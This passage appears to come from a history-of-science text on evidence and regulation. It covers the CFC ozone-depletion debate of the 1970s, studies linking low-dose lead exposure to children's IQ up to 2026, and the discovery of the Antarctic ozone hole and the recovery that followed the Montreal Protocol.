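OH + HCl → H₂O + Cl

Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, wrote that a chlorine atom destroys about 1,000 ozone molecules before it becomes hydrogen chloride. Rowland's figure for the atom's whole time in the stratosphere is about 100,000. Both figures can be right if hydroxyl frees the average atom from hydrogen chloride about 100 times before it sinks to the lower atmosphere and rain washes it out.

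Rowland (1987) later wrote that the work "suddenly took an ominous turn" when he and Molina found the chain reaction. Stolarski and Cicerone's paper was not yet in print, so the two had worked out the chlorine cycle themselves, and they learned of the earlier work from Johnston. *Nature* published their short account in June 1974, but few people noticed it. That September, they took five copies of a 150-page report to a meeting of the American Chemical Society. The society held a press conference, newspapers across the country covered the story, and they sent out about 250 more copies within weeks.

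### The predicted loss of 7 to 13 percent

Rowland and Molina predicted that ozone would eventually fall by 7 to 13 percent if CFC releases continued at their existing rate. Lubkin gives this as the 1972 rate of release, while AIP gives it as the 1974 rate of production. The prediction was for a steady state, many decades away, in which ultraviolet light would destroy CFCs as fast as people released them. Ozone would then settle at a lower level, because sunlight would still be making more of it.

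The estimate assumed that no process in the lower atmosphere removed a significant amount of the chlorofluorocarbons. It also assumed that the amount released each year would stay constant, although American fluorocarbon production had been growing by almost 9 percent a year. The model represented the atmosphere as a single column of air, with an average rate of mixing at each height. It used laboratory measurements of how fast the gases reacted with each other and left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, about which chemists knew almost nothing. Those reactions later proved essential to explaining the loss of ozone over Antarctica.

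Other groups had already built models to study supersonic aircraft and could add chlorine to them. Their results agreed to within a factor of about two, despite different assumptions about mixing and sunlight. But the groups used much the same chemistry, so their results were not fully independent. Laboratories revised the rates of three reactions. One revision multiplied the predicted ozone loss by about 1.4, and the other two together roughly halved it. Those three revisions alone would have cut the prediction by about 30 percent, which was small compared with the other uncertainties. Rowland said in 1975 that the prediction was essentially unchanged.

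According to Lubkin, modeled ozone loss by 1975 was only about 0.5 to 1 percent, and perhaps as much as 2 percent. Even if all releases stopped at once, CFCs already in the lower air would keep moving upward, and the loss would reach 1.3 to 3 percent. A National Academy of Sciences panel warned in July 1975 that waiting to measure a fall in ozone directly would make it too late to avoid more drastic effects. With a fast-acting poison, by contrast, a regulator can often remove the product when the first cases appear and expect the harm to stop.

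### The industry's objections

McCarthy told Congress in 1974 that the theory was "purely speculative with no concrete evidence," according to Multinational Monitor (1990). This was an overstatement, because laboratories had already measured the key reactions. However, no one had yet published a measurement of any chlorine compound in the stratosphere. In a newspaper advertisement in June 1975, DuPont promised to stop making chlorofluorocarbons if reputable evidence showed that they caused a health hazard by depleting ozone.

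Measurements soon resolved the doubts about whether CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke down there. In 1974 Lovelock flew on a Royal Air Force Hercules and found that CFC concentrations fell at an altitude of about eight kilometres. This was weak evidence of breakdown, because most CFC breakdown happens much higher. In 1975 two American research groups used balloons to carry up evacuated containers with valves that opened at chosen heights. They found that CFC-11 disappeared with altitude much as Rowland and Molina had predicted, and that it disappeared lower down than CFC-12, which absorbs the relevant ultraviolet light less strongly. The predicted profile changed little when Rowland varied the assumed rate of mixing, so the agreement was good evidence that ultraviolet light was destroying the gas.

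Alan Lazrus of the National Center for Atmospheric Research found that the proportion of hydrogen chloride in the balloon samples increased with height, as expected if chlorine were coming from gases breaking down in the stratosphere. Ward objected that later measurements of the amount differed greatly from the predictions. The samples also did not show that the released chlorine was destroying ozone. Researchers later found more direct evidence in the stratosphere when they detected chlorine monoxide, the intermediate in the ozone-destroying cycle.

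Some unknown process in the lower atmosphere might also have been removing CFCs before they could rise. Scientists checked this by comparing total releases with the amount still in the air, which accounts for all losses, including those nobody has identified. Testing possible processes one by one could not have settled the question, because someone could always suggest another. By 1995 the comparison gave lifetimes of 50 years for CFC-11 and 102 years for CFC-12, both within the ranges that researchers had calculated in the 1970s.

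The industry's most serious chemical objection was that the first models had left out chlorine nitrate, which forms when chlorine monoxide combines with nitrogen dioxide and holds chlorine in a form that does not attack ozone. Ward expected that including it would considerably reduce the predicted damage. The National Academy of Sciences delayed its main report to account for it. According to Lawrence Hall of Science, the report of September 1976 still predicted an ozone loss of 6 to 7.5 percent if emissions stayed at their 1973 level. The objection was scientifically sound, but the predicted loss was large enough for the academy to call for prompt action.

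Ward also pointed out, correctly, that no one could see the predicted loss in ozone records. Ozone at middle latitudes varied by about 10 percent from day to day in winter and by 25 percent between seasons. Over the northern hemisphere it had risen by 5 to 10 percent between 1955 and 1970 and had since fallen by about 2 percent, probably for natural reasons. A loss of 1 percent could easily go unnoticed among these changes, so the failure to detect it was weak evidence against the theory.

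Ward argued that waiting until 1978, when more results would be in, would add at most 0.5 percent to the eventual ozone loss. For spray cans in the United States alone, he put the effect at just over 0.1 percent, about the same as moving eight miles closer to the equator, where ozone is naturally thinner. If the models were right and restrictions followed on time, this was a fair argument for one short delay, but it would have been a poor one for repeated delays because the losses would add up.

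CFC makers did not want the government to restrict the gases until it found that harm was probable, much as Robert Kehoe had demanded evidence of harm from leaded gasoline in 1925. The CFC makers also spent over a million dollars in 1975 on outside research, including work on an instrument to measure chlorine monoxide in the stratosphere. The United States banned most uses of CFCs in spray cans from 1978, before anyone had measured a loss of ozone attributable to the gases.

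## Evidence that low doses of lead harm the brain, 1970s to 2026

By the late 1960s the geochemist Clair Patterson had shown that Americans carried far more lead than they would have naturally, but he had no measurements of what it did to them. In the 1970s researchers began studying whether lead harmed children's intelligence, which nobody had tested in the 1920s. The effect is hard to detect because it is small compared with the ordinary differences in intelligence between children.

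### Why a small loss is invisible in one child

Psychologists scale IQ tests so that the average score is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores spread around the average, is 15. Suppose lead lowers a child's score from 100 to 95. Her score is still ordinary, and many children get the same score for other reasons. Her doctor cannot know what she would have scored without the lead.

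The loss is much easier to see in a large population. IQ scores roughly follow a normal curve, with about 2.3 percent of children scoring below 70, two standard deviations under the average. If every child loses 5 points, the average falls to 95. A score of 70 is then only 1.67 standard deviations below average, and the share of children scoring lower rises to 4.8 percent, or from about 23,000 to 48,000 in a million. The share above 130 falls from 2.3 percent to 1 percent. Real losses vary from child to child, but a small drop in the average can still more than double the number of children with very low scores.

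A researcher needs about 140 children in each of two groups to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 5-point difference in average IQ, and nearly 900 in each to detect a 2-point difference. The Surgeon General's committee of 1925 examined 252 men, so it would probably have missed a 2-point loss even if it had given them intelligence tests.

### Lead in children's teeth

Lead in blood comes partly from recent intake and partly from lead leaving the bones, so a blood test at age seven can miss heavy exposure at age two. Herbert Needleman, a paediatrician and psychiatrist in Boston, instead measured lead in the dentine of baby teeth, which reflects exposure over a longer period. In 1979 he and his colleagues compared 58 children with high dentine lead and 100 with low dentine lead. None had clinical signs of lead poisoning. The high-lead group scored about 4 points lower on an IQ test, and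 teachers rated children with more lead as more distractible, impulsive and disorganised.

Ten years later, reading disabilities were 5.8 times as common among children in the high-lead group as in the low-lead group, and the risk of leaving school early was 7.4 times as high, according to a review by Lanphear (2024) in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. These ratios are imprecise because the groups were small. *Human Health Risks from Low-Level Environmental Exposures* nevertheless dates the first convincing evidence of IQ loss at fairly low exposures to 1979.

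Claire Ernhart, a psychologist who ran a study of lead in Cleveland, was one of Needleman's main critics. In 1991 she and another psychologist, Sandra Scarr, made a formal complaint about how he had selected children and analysed the results. The University of Pittsburgh, where Needleman then worked, investigated and held a hearing. In 1992 the hearing board found no scientific misconduct, though the dispute revealed errors in the paper. By then other researchers had used a stronger design to study lead and intelligence in several countries.

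### Following children from birth

In a prospective cohort study, researchers enrol children at or near birth, measure their blood lead repeatedly and test their intelligence years later. *Testing Lead's Limits* (Mead, 2008) describes one such study in Rochester, New York, in which each child had up to eight blood tests between the ages of six months and six years. The examiner who gave the IQ test did not know the children's lead levels.

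Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2005), in *Low-Level Environmental Lead Exposure and Children's Intellectual Function*, combined seven of these cohorts, with 1,333 children in all:

| Cohort | Children | Average peak blood lead (µg/dL) | Children who never reached 7.5 µg/dL | Average IQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 116 | 12.0 | 13 | 116 |
| Cincinnati | 221 | 17.9 | 1 | 87 |
| Cleveland | 160 | 18.0 | 1 | 87 |
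| Mexico City | 99 | 15.0 | 8 | 108 |
| Port Pirie, Australia | 324 | 27.0 | 0 | 106 |
| Rochester | 182 | 9.0 | 69 | 85 |
| Yugoslavia | 231 | 23.8 | 11 | 74 |

Lanphear and colleagues estimated the effect of lead by comparing children within each cohort, because the towns also differed in their families and in the tests they used. In Yugoslavia, for example, the researchers had removed some culturally specific questions without replacing them, which lowered the scores. Comparing only the towns could wrongly suggest that lead raises IQ. Port Pirie, a town with a large lead smelter, had the highest average peak lead level and an above-average IQ, while Rochester had the lowest lead level and a much lower IQ.

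They also adjusted for the mother's IQ and education, the child's birth weight, and a score for how much stimulation and care the home provided. A curve based on the natural logarithm of blood lead fitted the data best. If one child has blood lead A and a similar child has a higher level B, the estimated difference in IQ is:

IQ points lost = 2.70 × ln(B / A)

Each doubling of blood lead is associated with a loss of about 1.9 IQ points. An increase from 2.4 to 30 µg/dL, a range that covers most of the children, is associated with a loss of 6.9 points (95 percent confidence interval, 4.2 to 9.4). The researchers found no threshold below which lead appeared harmless, although Robert Kehoe had taught that one existed.

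In *Erratum*, Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2019) corrected two mistakes in the analysis's Boston figures. They had used an IQ score that covered only part of the test, and they had converted some of the blood lead values incorrectly. The corrections changed the estimated loss at 10 µg/dL only slightly, from 6.2 IQ points to 6.4.

### The dispute over the slope at low levels

The logarithmic curve is steepest where blood lead is lowest. IQ falls by 3.9 points as blood lead rises from 2.4 to 10 µg/dL, but by only 1.1 points as it rises from 20 to 30. If that is right, early researchers were looking where the effect was hardest to find, because their comparison groups also had a lot of lead in their blood. Detecting the 1.1-point difference between children at 20 and 30 µg/dL would take nearly 3,000 children in each group.

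Lanphear and colleagues tested for the steeper slope by comparing the 103 children whose blood lead never reached 7.5 µg/dL with the other 1,230. Each extra microgram per decilitre was associated with a loss of 2.94 points in the low-lead group and 0.16 points in the other group. The confidence interval for the low-lead group was wide, from 0.71 to 5.16. When they divided the children at 10 µg/dL instead, the slope was again steeper in the lower group, but the difference was not statistically significant.

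Ernhart had contributed the Cleveland data and helped plan the analysis, but she withdrew as an author because she disagreed with its conclusions. In *Effects of Lead on IQ in Children* (Ernhart, 2006), she pointed out that 67 percent of the 103 children came from Rochester. Researchers there had assessed the children's homes at age two, not around the time of the IQ test, and the cohort had grown from 154 children at age five to 182 at age six. She also objected that three of the four measures of lead exposure showed no significant association with IQ in the low-lead groups. The researchers had concentrated on the fourth, the blood test closest in time to the IQ test.

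Lanphear, Hornung and colleagues (2006), in *Lead and IQ in Children*, replied that they had agreed in advance to use whichever measure was most strongly associated with IQ, and that Ernhart had been part of that agreement. Fixing the rule in advance prevents researchers from changing it after seeing the results, but this rule still favours a large estimate. The choice mattered fairly little in the full data, because all four measures showed a clear loss of IQ. Among the 103 children, the lifetime average lead level gave a slope similar to the main one, but just short of statistical significance. The main result also held when the researchers added the other available controls. They said Rochester's numbers had grown because families who had been too busy earlier came back.

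Their reply about Rochester is less convincing. They said that leaving out the cohort changed the overall slope by less than 3 percent. The 2005 paper is inconsistent on this point, because the slope it prints without Rochester, 2.36, is about 13 percent below the overall slope of 2.70. Either figure supports an effect of lead in general, but neither shows whether the slope is steeper at low levels. Without Rochester, only 34 children would remain in the group below 7.5 µg/dL.

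A 2013 reanalysis of the same data also found a curved relationship over the full range, but a straight line fitted adequately below 10 µg/dL. The logarithmic curve can't continue to zero, because the predicted loss per microgram would grow without limit. For an increase from 0.016 µg/dL, the estimated natural level, to 1 µg/dL, the formula predicts a loss of 11 points, but no one has tested children with so little lead in their blood.

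*An international pooled analysis for obtaining a benchmark dose* (2013) used these cohorts to estimate the blood lead level that lowers a child's IQ by one point. The lower confidence limit, which regulators use as a cautious starting point, was about 0.1 to 1.0 µg/dL.

### Poverty and parents' intelligence

Children from poor families tend to have more lead in their blood, often because they live in old housing or near traffic and factories. They also tend to score lower on IQ tests for reasons other than lead. Poverty could therefore produce an association between lead and IQ even if lead had no effect on IQ, a problem epidemiologists call confounding.

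In the 2005 analysis, adjusting for the mother, the home and birth weight reduced the slope from 4.66 to 2.70, or by 42 percent. Critics argue that if rough measures of family background account for this much, better measures might account for more. Ernhart notes that parental intelligence and the quality of a home are hard to measure. Pocock, Smith and Baghurst (1994), in *Environmental lead and children's intelligence*, reviewed earlier studies and, by her account, found a loss of about 2 points between 10 and 20 µg/dL. They thought the loss might reflect incomplete control of confounding, selection bias or reverse causality. Reverse causality could occur if children who develop slowly put more dust and paint in their mouths and so take in more lead.

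Van Landingham, Fuller and Schoof, who work for the consulting firm Ramboll, made a more detailed case in *The effect of confounding variables in studies of lead exposure and IQ* (2020). They reanalysed the seven cohorts and let the effect of lead vary with the mother's IQ, her education and the home score. They concluded that these influences might exceed or obscure the effect of lead below 5 µg/dL. However, their logarithmic model estimated a loss of 8.2 IQ points at 10 µg/dL, more than the 2005 estimate. Some of their results for individual cities implied that a child's IQ fell as the mother's education rose, which they acknowledged made no sense.

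They also cite evidence that family and social factors explain more than half of the variation in children's cognitive ability, while lead explains only 1 or 2 percent. A factor that explains so little of the variation can still have an important effect. If half the children in a town lost 4 points because of lead and the other half lost none, lead would explain less than 2 percent of the variation in their scores.

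Adjustment can also remove some of lead's real effect. A mother who took in lead as a child may have a lower IQ because of it, and controlling for her IQ would then hide part of the damage lead did in her family.

Animal experiments are the best answer to the objection about poverty, because the experimenter decides which animals get lead. Lanphear and colleagues acknowledged that their observational study could not prove causation and pointed to experiments in which lead impaired rodents and monkeys. These experiments make it very likely that lead harms the developing brain, but they can't show exactly how many IQ points a child loses.

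*Quantifying uncertainty* (Sell, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026), a review that combined 12 studies, shows how uncertain that number is. It estimated a loss of 2.45 points each time blood lead rises by a factor of about 2.7, with a confidence interval of 1.08 to 3.82. A child whose blood lead is 5 µg/dL instead of 1 would lose about 3.9 points, with a range of 1.7 to 6.1. Two of the studies, in Canada and northern Italy, found almost no effect, but the children in both had low blood lead levels that varied little. Less precise studies tended to report larger losses, perhaps because some small studies with weak results were never published. Without the two studies at high risk of bias, the estimated loss was 2.14 points, still clearly above zero.

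### Gasoline and the national blood survey

Americans burned about 89 billion gallons of gasoline in 1970, at an average of 2.2 grams of lead per gallon. Cerling, Fernandez and Smith (2026), in *Lead in archived hair documents a decline in lead exposure to humans*, calculate that this was 960 grams of lead per person. For comparison, an autopsy study from 1975 found an average of 165 milligrams of lead in the bodies of British men.

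From 1974 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required filling stations to sell unleaded gasoline. New cars needed it because lead ruined their catalytic converters, which remove other pollutants from exhaust. The agency also began to limit the lead in ordinary gasoline on health grounds. Lead use therefore started to fall before researchers had good evidence about its effect on IQ.

Between 1976 and 1980, the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey happened to be measuring blood lead in a sample chosen to represent the country's whole population. Lanphear's review reports that average blood lead fell from 15 µg/dL to 9 µg/dL over those four years. Government researchers compared the blood results with the amount of lead used in gasoline during the same periods and found that the two fell closely together.

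A correlation over four years would be weak evidence by itself, because other things were changing too, such as food companies replacing lead-soldered cans. But chemists already knew that exhaust put lead into the air and dust, and paint in old houses could not have disappeared fast enough to explain a 40 percent drop. The survey results also contradicted the companies' old argument that gasoline contributed little to the lead in people's bodies.

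The EPA used these results when it considered a much stricter limit. Its analysts estimated how far children's blood lead would fall under the new rule and how many fewer children would need treatment. They then estimated the savings on medical care and special schooling, and found that the benefits far outweighed the cost to refiners. In 1985 the agency reduced the limit from 1.1 grams of lead per gallon to 0.5, and in January 1986 to 0.1. A complete ban for road vehicles took effect in 1996.

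Health officials meanwhile kept lowering the blood lead level they considered too high for a child. It was 60 µg/dL before 1970, 25 in 1985 and 10 in 1991. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention said in 2012 that it knew of no safe level. Since 2021 it has used 3.5 µg/dL, about a seventh of the average American's level in 1965, to identify children with unusually high exposure.

### What happened after the phase-out

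*The impact of environmental pollution and climate change on hypertension* reports that average blood lead in American adults fell from 13.1 µg/dL in 1976–1980 to 2.76 in 1988–1994 and 0.93 in 2017–2020. The total drop was 93 percent, but the latest figure is still nearly 60 times the estimated natural level. Lead from old exhaust remains in soil, and people also take in lead from old paint and pipes.

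Cerling and colleagues extended the record back to 1916 with 47 hair samples from people around Salt Lake City. Participants gave a recent sample and one their families had kept from childhood. The hair averaged 60.5 parts per million of lead in the 1960s, 49.7 in the 1970s, 14.9 in the 1980s and 0.5 in 2020–2024. Katarzyna Kordas, an epidemiologist who was not involved in the study, told Scientific American (*A century of hair clippings show lead exposure rates have plummeted*) that the trend was remarkably clear even in such a small group.

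The 120-fold fall in hair lead since the 1960s is much larger than the 14-fold fall in adults' blood lead since the late 1970s. The hair study starts earlier and covers a region that had two large smelters, which closed by the early 1970s. Hair also collects lead directly from dirty air. The early samples came from children and the recent ones from the same people after they had grown up, so age may explain some of the difference. Blood surveys better show how much lead got into Americans' bodies, but they do not go back nearly as far.

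Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021. Small piston-engine aircraft still use it, and by the late 2010s they produced about half of US lead emissions to the air. In 2024 Congress required airports that sold leaded aviation gasoline to keep it available until the end of 2030, or until they could offer a suitable unleaded replacement.

Smelting, battery recycling, electronic waste, paint, cookware and spices still expose people to lead in many countries. Lanphear's review puts the worldwide loss for 2019 at 765 million IQ points, equivalent to 5 or 6 points for each of the roughly 140 million children born that year. The total depends heavily on how steeply IQ falls as exposure rises at low levels. If the total is proportionally as uncertain as the estimate by Sell and colleagues, the true figure could be between about 340 million and 1.2 billion points.

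The same review attributes 5.5 million deaths from cardiovascular disease in 2019 to lead. Confounding is a problem for this estimate too, because smoking and poverty also contribute to heart disease. In 1925 Yandell Henderson of Yale warned that leaded gasoline would cause slow poisoning "with hardening of the arteries." Sell and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2023 people in the European Union lost 3.4 million years of healthy life (range 2.7 to 4.0 million) to illness and early death caused by lead.

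## The Antarctic ozone hole and the models that missed it, 1974 to 2026

After the American ban on most CFC spray cans in 1978, scientists still expected ozone loss to be small and slow, and thought they would see it first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres. In 1985 three British scientists reported that the ozone layer over an Antarctic research station had thinned by about a third in spring.

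### Predictions before the discovery

Estimates of how much ozone CFCs would eventually destroy changed several times after Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina published theirs in 1974:

| Estimate | Eventual loss of ozone | CFC releases held constant at |
|---|---|---|
| Rowland and Molina, 1974 | 7 to 13 percent | Early 1970s level |
| National Academy of Sciences, 1976 | 6 to 7.5 percent | 1973 level |
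| National Academy of Sciences, 1979 | 16.5 percent | Mid-1970s level |
| Models in use in 1981 | 5 to 7 percent | Mid-1970s level |

The last two figures come from the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), which an industry panel submitted to a United Nations committee. Much of the drop after 1979 came from new laboratory measurements, which showed that three reactions that use up hydroxyl were faster than chemists had thought. The models then had less hydroxyl to free chlorine from hydrogen chloride, so more chlorine stayed in that harmless form. The ozone loss up to 1980 was also only 0.5 to 0.8 percent in the models, compared with the academy's figure of 2.1 percent.

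The panel based its main argument for waiting on measurements from ground stations. Three groups had looked for a trend in ozone between 1970 and 1979. The University of Wisconsin found a rise of 0.8 percent (plus or minus 1.35), Princeton 1.7 percent (plus or minus 2.0) and DuPont 1.0 percent (plus or minus 1.2). All three ranges include zero, so the measurements showed no clear change, although the panel described them as slight increases.

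The Wisconsin group also checked whether its 36 stations represented the whole globe. Satellite readings near the stations showed trends similar to those in the full set of satellite readings. The Chemical Manufacturers Association concluded that the stations could detect a change of 1 to 2 percent per decade and were therefore "an early warning system." By this reasoning, regulators could wait until the theory was reliable or the stations measured a significant loss. Waiting was reasonable if ozone declined slowly and fairly evenly around the world.

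The same paper contained hints that the polar regions might be different. Newer models that included latitude and season put the greatest loss at the poles in winter, although the predicted loss was still small. Models also predicted more hydrogen chloride than researchers measured at lower altitudes, especially at high latitudes. Some scientists speculated that an unknown process was removing chlorine there. Other measurements suggested that the models had too much active chlorine in the lower stratosphere and so overestimated ozone loss.

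Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, who worked on NASA's satellite ozone data at the time, recall in *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (2018) that scientists expected global ozone to decline by only about 1 percent per decade. Scientists expected to see the decline first at an altitude of about 40 kilometres because ozone varies relatively little there. But that region holds only a small part of the ozone layer, so even a large loss there would barely change the total.

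### The record at Halley

The British had measured ozone at Halley, a station on the Antarctic coast, since the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58. They used a Dobson spectrophotometer, which compares the brightness of sunlight at two ultraviolet wavelengths. Ozone absorbs one strongly and the other weakly, so the difference shows how much ozone is overhead. One Dobson unit corresponds to a layer of pure ozone 0.01 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure, so Halley's early October readings of around 300 units meant a layer about 3 millimetres thick.

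Spring ozone began to fall in the mid-1970s at Halley and Faraday, another British station, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *25th anniversary of the discovery of the ozone hole*. By 1984 the ozone layer over Halley was about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades. Jonathan Shanklin, who analysed the readings with Joseph Farman and Brian Gardiner, at first thought the loss was "perhaps peculiar to Antarctica, and only of scientific interest," according to UKRI's *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*.

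The British group had looked for confirmation before publishing. On 10 October 1983, Shanklin wrote to NASA's Wallops Island centre about readings of around 200 units. He asked whether satellites had recorded the same thing and whether the 1982 eruption of the Mexican volcano El Chichón might be responsible. Wallops replied that it had passed the letter to a colleague who worked on ozone, but Bhartia and McPeters found no record that the colleague contacted the satellite team at another NASA centre. According to most histories of the discovery, Farman also distrusted his ageing instrument and waited for readings from a replacement. Ozone was low again in the spring of 1984, which made a temporary effect of the volcano less likely.

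In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported the ozone loss in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. They blamed chlorine, and thought the extreme cold over Antarctica explained why the loss occurred only in spring. Their records of wind and temperature showed no change that could account for the loss. They also criticised assessments based on models of a single column of air at 30° north, which scientists often accepted by default as global estimates.

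### What happened to the satellite data

NASA's Nimbus 7 satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. In the popular story, as told in the Lawrence Hall of Science's *The Loss of ’84 and the Surprise of ’85*, NASA scientists programmed the computer to ignore readings outside the expected range, and found the low values only after Farman's team had reported theirs.

The software did handle low values poorly. It estimated ozone by comparing the ultraviolet light scattered back to the satellite with the amounts expected from 21 standard ozone profiles. The ozone totals in these profiles ranged from 200 to 650 Dobson units, so the software's estimates were unreliable far outside that range. It flagged values below 180 units as suspect but did not delete them.

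Bhartia and McPeters say that NASA's team noticed the flags well before the British paper appeared. Contamination had damaged the satellite's instruments within a year of launch, and the team was about nine months behind while it corrected the data. It processed the October 1983 readings in June 1984. Gavin Schmidt's *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* (2017) dates this to August. A sudden increase in flagged values over Antarctica made the team suspect a fault in the satellite, but it soon ruled that out.

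The team then compared the satellite data with ground readings from the South Pole station, which NASA had long used to check satellites. The station had reported about 300 units, roughly twice the satellite values, but its staff had read the wrong channels on their instrument, and its scientists withdrew the data in 1986. Halley's readings would have supported the satellite data, but the British had not sent them to the world ozone data centre. Shigeru Chubachi had reported low ozone over Japan's Syowa station in 1984, but few scientists noticed his conference paper.

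Correct readings from the South Pole in October 1984 finally matched the satellite data. That December the NASA team submitted a summary of its findings to a conference in Prague. At the conference in August 1985, Bhartia presented a map of the ozone hole, which showed that the loss extended across the whole continent.

Farman doubted that NASA had been paying attention. He told a British Library interviewer that the software had flagged about 70 percent of one October's data while "no-one was looking at it." The conference summary is good evidence that NASA had found the low values before May 1985. The claim that its staff spotted the problem within hours of processing the data is harder to verify. Gavin Schmidt blames poor communication between research groups for much of the delay. Three groups had measurements that could have helped the others, and the group whose data NASA checked first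 had made a mistake.

### The missing chemistry

The chlorine cycle that Rowland and Molina described needs single oxygen atoms to free chlorine from chlorine monoxide. Those atoms are scarce in the lower stratosphere, especially in early spring when the sun is low over Antarctica. Most chlorine there is also normally bound in hydrogen chloride (HCl) and chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂), which chemists call reservoir compounds because they store chlorine that other reactions can release.

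In winter, strong winds circle Antarctica and isolate the air inside them. This polar vortex gets very cold in the months without sunlight. Below about −78°C, nitric acid and water begin to condense into polar stratospheric clouds. In 1986 Susan Solomon, Rowland and two colleagues proposed that the reservoir compounds react on the surfaces of the cloud particles:

HCl + ClONO₂ → Cl₂ + HNO₃

The reaction is extremely slow when both compounds are gases, but laboratory experiments soon showed that it is fast on ice. The chlorine gas (Cl₂) escapes into the air, while the nitric acid (HNO₃) stays in the particles. Some particles grow heavy enough to sink and take the nitrogen with them. This leaves less nitrogen dioxide in the air to combine with chlorine monoxide and turn it back into chlorine nitrate.

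Little ozone disappears while it is dark. When sunlight returns in late winter and spring, even weak light can split chlorine gas into two atoms. The atoms attack ozone as before, but there is now so much chlorine monoxide that its molecules often meet each other and join in pairs, called dimers. Luisa and Mario Molina worked out how sunlight breaks the dimer apart and releases the chlorine again:

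2 × (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂)

ClO + ClO → Cl₂O₂

Cl₂O₂ + sunlight → Cl + ClOO

ClOO → Cl + O₂

Net: 2 O₃ → 3 O₂

The two chlorine atoms that start the cycle are free again at the end, and no step needs an unbound oxygen atom. The cycle can therefore run quickly at altitudes of about 12 to 20 kilometres, where much of the Antarctic ozone is. A similar cycle with bromine destroys additional ozone.

A dimer forms when two molecules of chlorine monoxide meet, so doubling the concentration of chlorine monoxide makes dimers form about four times as fast. This helps explain why a steady rise in chlorine produced such an abrupt fall in ozone. The destruction stops when the air warms enough for the clouds to evaporate or when almost no ozone remains at those altitudes. Later in the spring the vortex breaks up and ozone-rich air flows in. The Arctic usually loses much less ozone because its vortex is warmer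 and breaks up more easily.

### The flights of 1987

Two other explanations were still credible when the first satellite maps became public. Air containing little ozone might have risen from below, or the solar cycle might have produced extra nitrogen oxides that destroyed ozone. In August and September 1987, NASA and its partners flew research aircraft from Punta Arenas in southern Chile to test these explanations. An ER-2, a version of the U-2 spy plane, entered the vortex at about 18 kilometres, and a DC-8 carried more instruments at lower altitudes.

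The ER-2 found unusually little nitrous oxide in the vortex, which meant that the air had sunk from higher up. Nitrous oxide comes from the ground, so air that had risen into the vortex should have been rich in it. The aircraft also found too little reactive nitrogen for the solar explanation.

James Anderson of Harvard had an instrument on the ER-2 that measured chlorine monoxide. On 23 August the gas was abundant inside the vortex, but ozone had not yet fallen much. By 16 September ozone had fallen by more than half where chlorine monoxide was abundant. As the aircraft crossed the edge of the vortex, the two gases now varied in opposite directions, even over short distances.

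The chlorine monoxide appeared before the ozone disappeared, which made it much less likely that both gases changed at the edge of the vortex only because the air on each side had a different history. There was also enough chlorine monoxide to account for most of the ozone loss at the reaction rates chemists had measured. Schmidt calls the evidence from the campaign definitive.

### Why the warning system failed

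Chemists had known for eleven years that chlorine from CFCs could destroy ozone. The models correctly included this general mechanism but left out the surface reactions and the dimer cycle. Their estimates of eventual ozone loss had changed by a factor of about three as chemists revised the reaction rates, but those revisions could not have revealed a process missing from the models. Some later models included latitude but still lacked the chemistry that made the polar spring different.

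The models were wrong about where ozone would be lost and how fast. Ozone over Halley fell by a third in roughly a decade, while the expected global loss was about 1 percent. Comparing a local loss with a global average exaggerates the error, but people and wildlife under the hole receive the local dose of ultraviolet light.

A global average can also hide a hole. Suppose that the hole covers 25 million square kilometres, about 5 percent of the Earth's surface, and that a third of its ozone is missing for two months each year. The effect on the global annual average is roughly:

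5 percent × 1/3 × 2/12 ≈ 0.3 percent.

The industry's network could detect a change only if it reached 1 to 2 percent over a decade, so its average could have stayed within the margin of error while the hole formed. October readings from the Antarctic stations would have easily shown the loss if examined separately, but the models gave no strong reason to do so.

The proposal to wait for a measured loss of ozone also had a weakness that a National Academy of Sciences panel had pointed out in 1975. By the time scientists discovered the ozone hole, the air already held enough CFCs to cause many more.

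### The Montreal Protocol and recovery

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, the same day as the ER-2 flight that recorded the deep ozone loss. Scientists had not yet settled the cause of the hole. Bhartia and McPeters write that the hole arguably did not directly influence the signing, but they have no doubt it helped the public and governments accept the controls that followed.

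The original treaty required industrial countries to freeze their production and consumption of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve them by the end of the 1990s. Developing countries had ten more years. In 1990, governments agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and they later brought the deadline forward to 1996 for industrial countries, with exemptions for a few essential uses. Developing countries had until 2010. Every country eventually ratified the treaty.

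Compliance has been good overall, despite unexpected emissions of CFC-11 that monitoring revealed in 2018. Ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that they have since fallen about a third of the way back to their level before the hole. The 2022 international assessment projected that ozone would return to 1980 levels around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their policies in place.

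Weather makes the size of the hole a poor measure of progress from one year to the next. In 2025 the hole was one of the smallest in decades. At its worst that year, about 36.7 million tons of ozone were missing, compared with an average of 50.1 million between 1990 and 2010, according to WMO (2026). In 2026 the hole was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the large area mainly to a strong and persistent polar vortex, and notes that ozone levels inside the hole were higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s.

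The 2026 hole reached 10.5 million square miles on 18 September. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chemical levels had been the same as in 2000. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports his estimate and says recovery is expected in the 2070s, somewhat later than the date given in the 2022 assessment.

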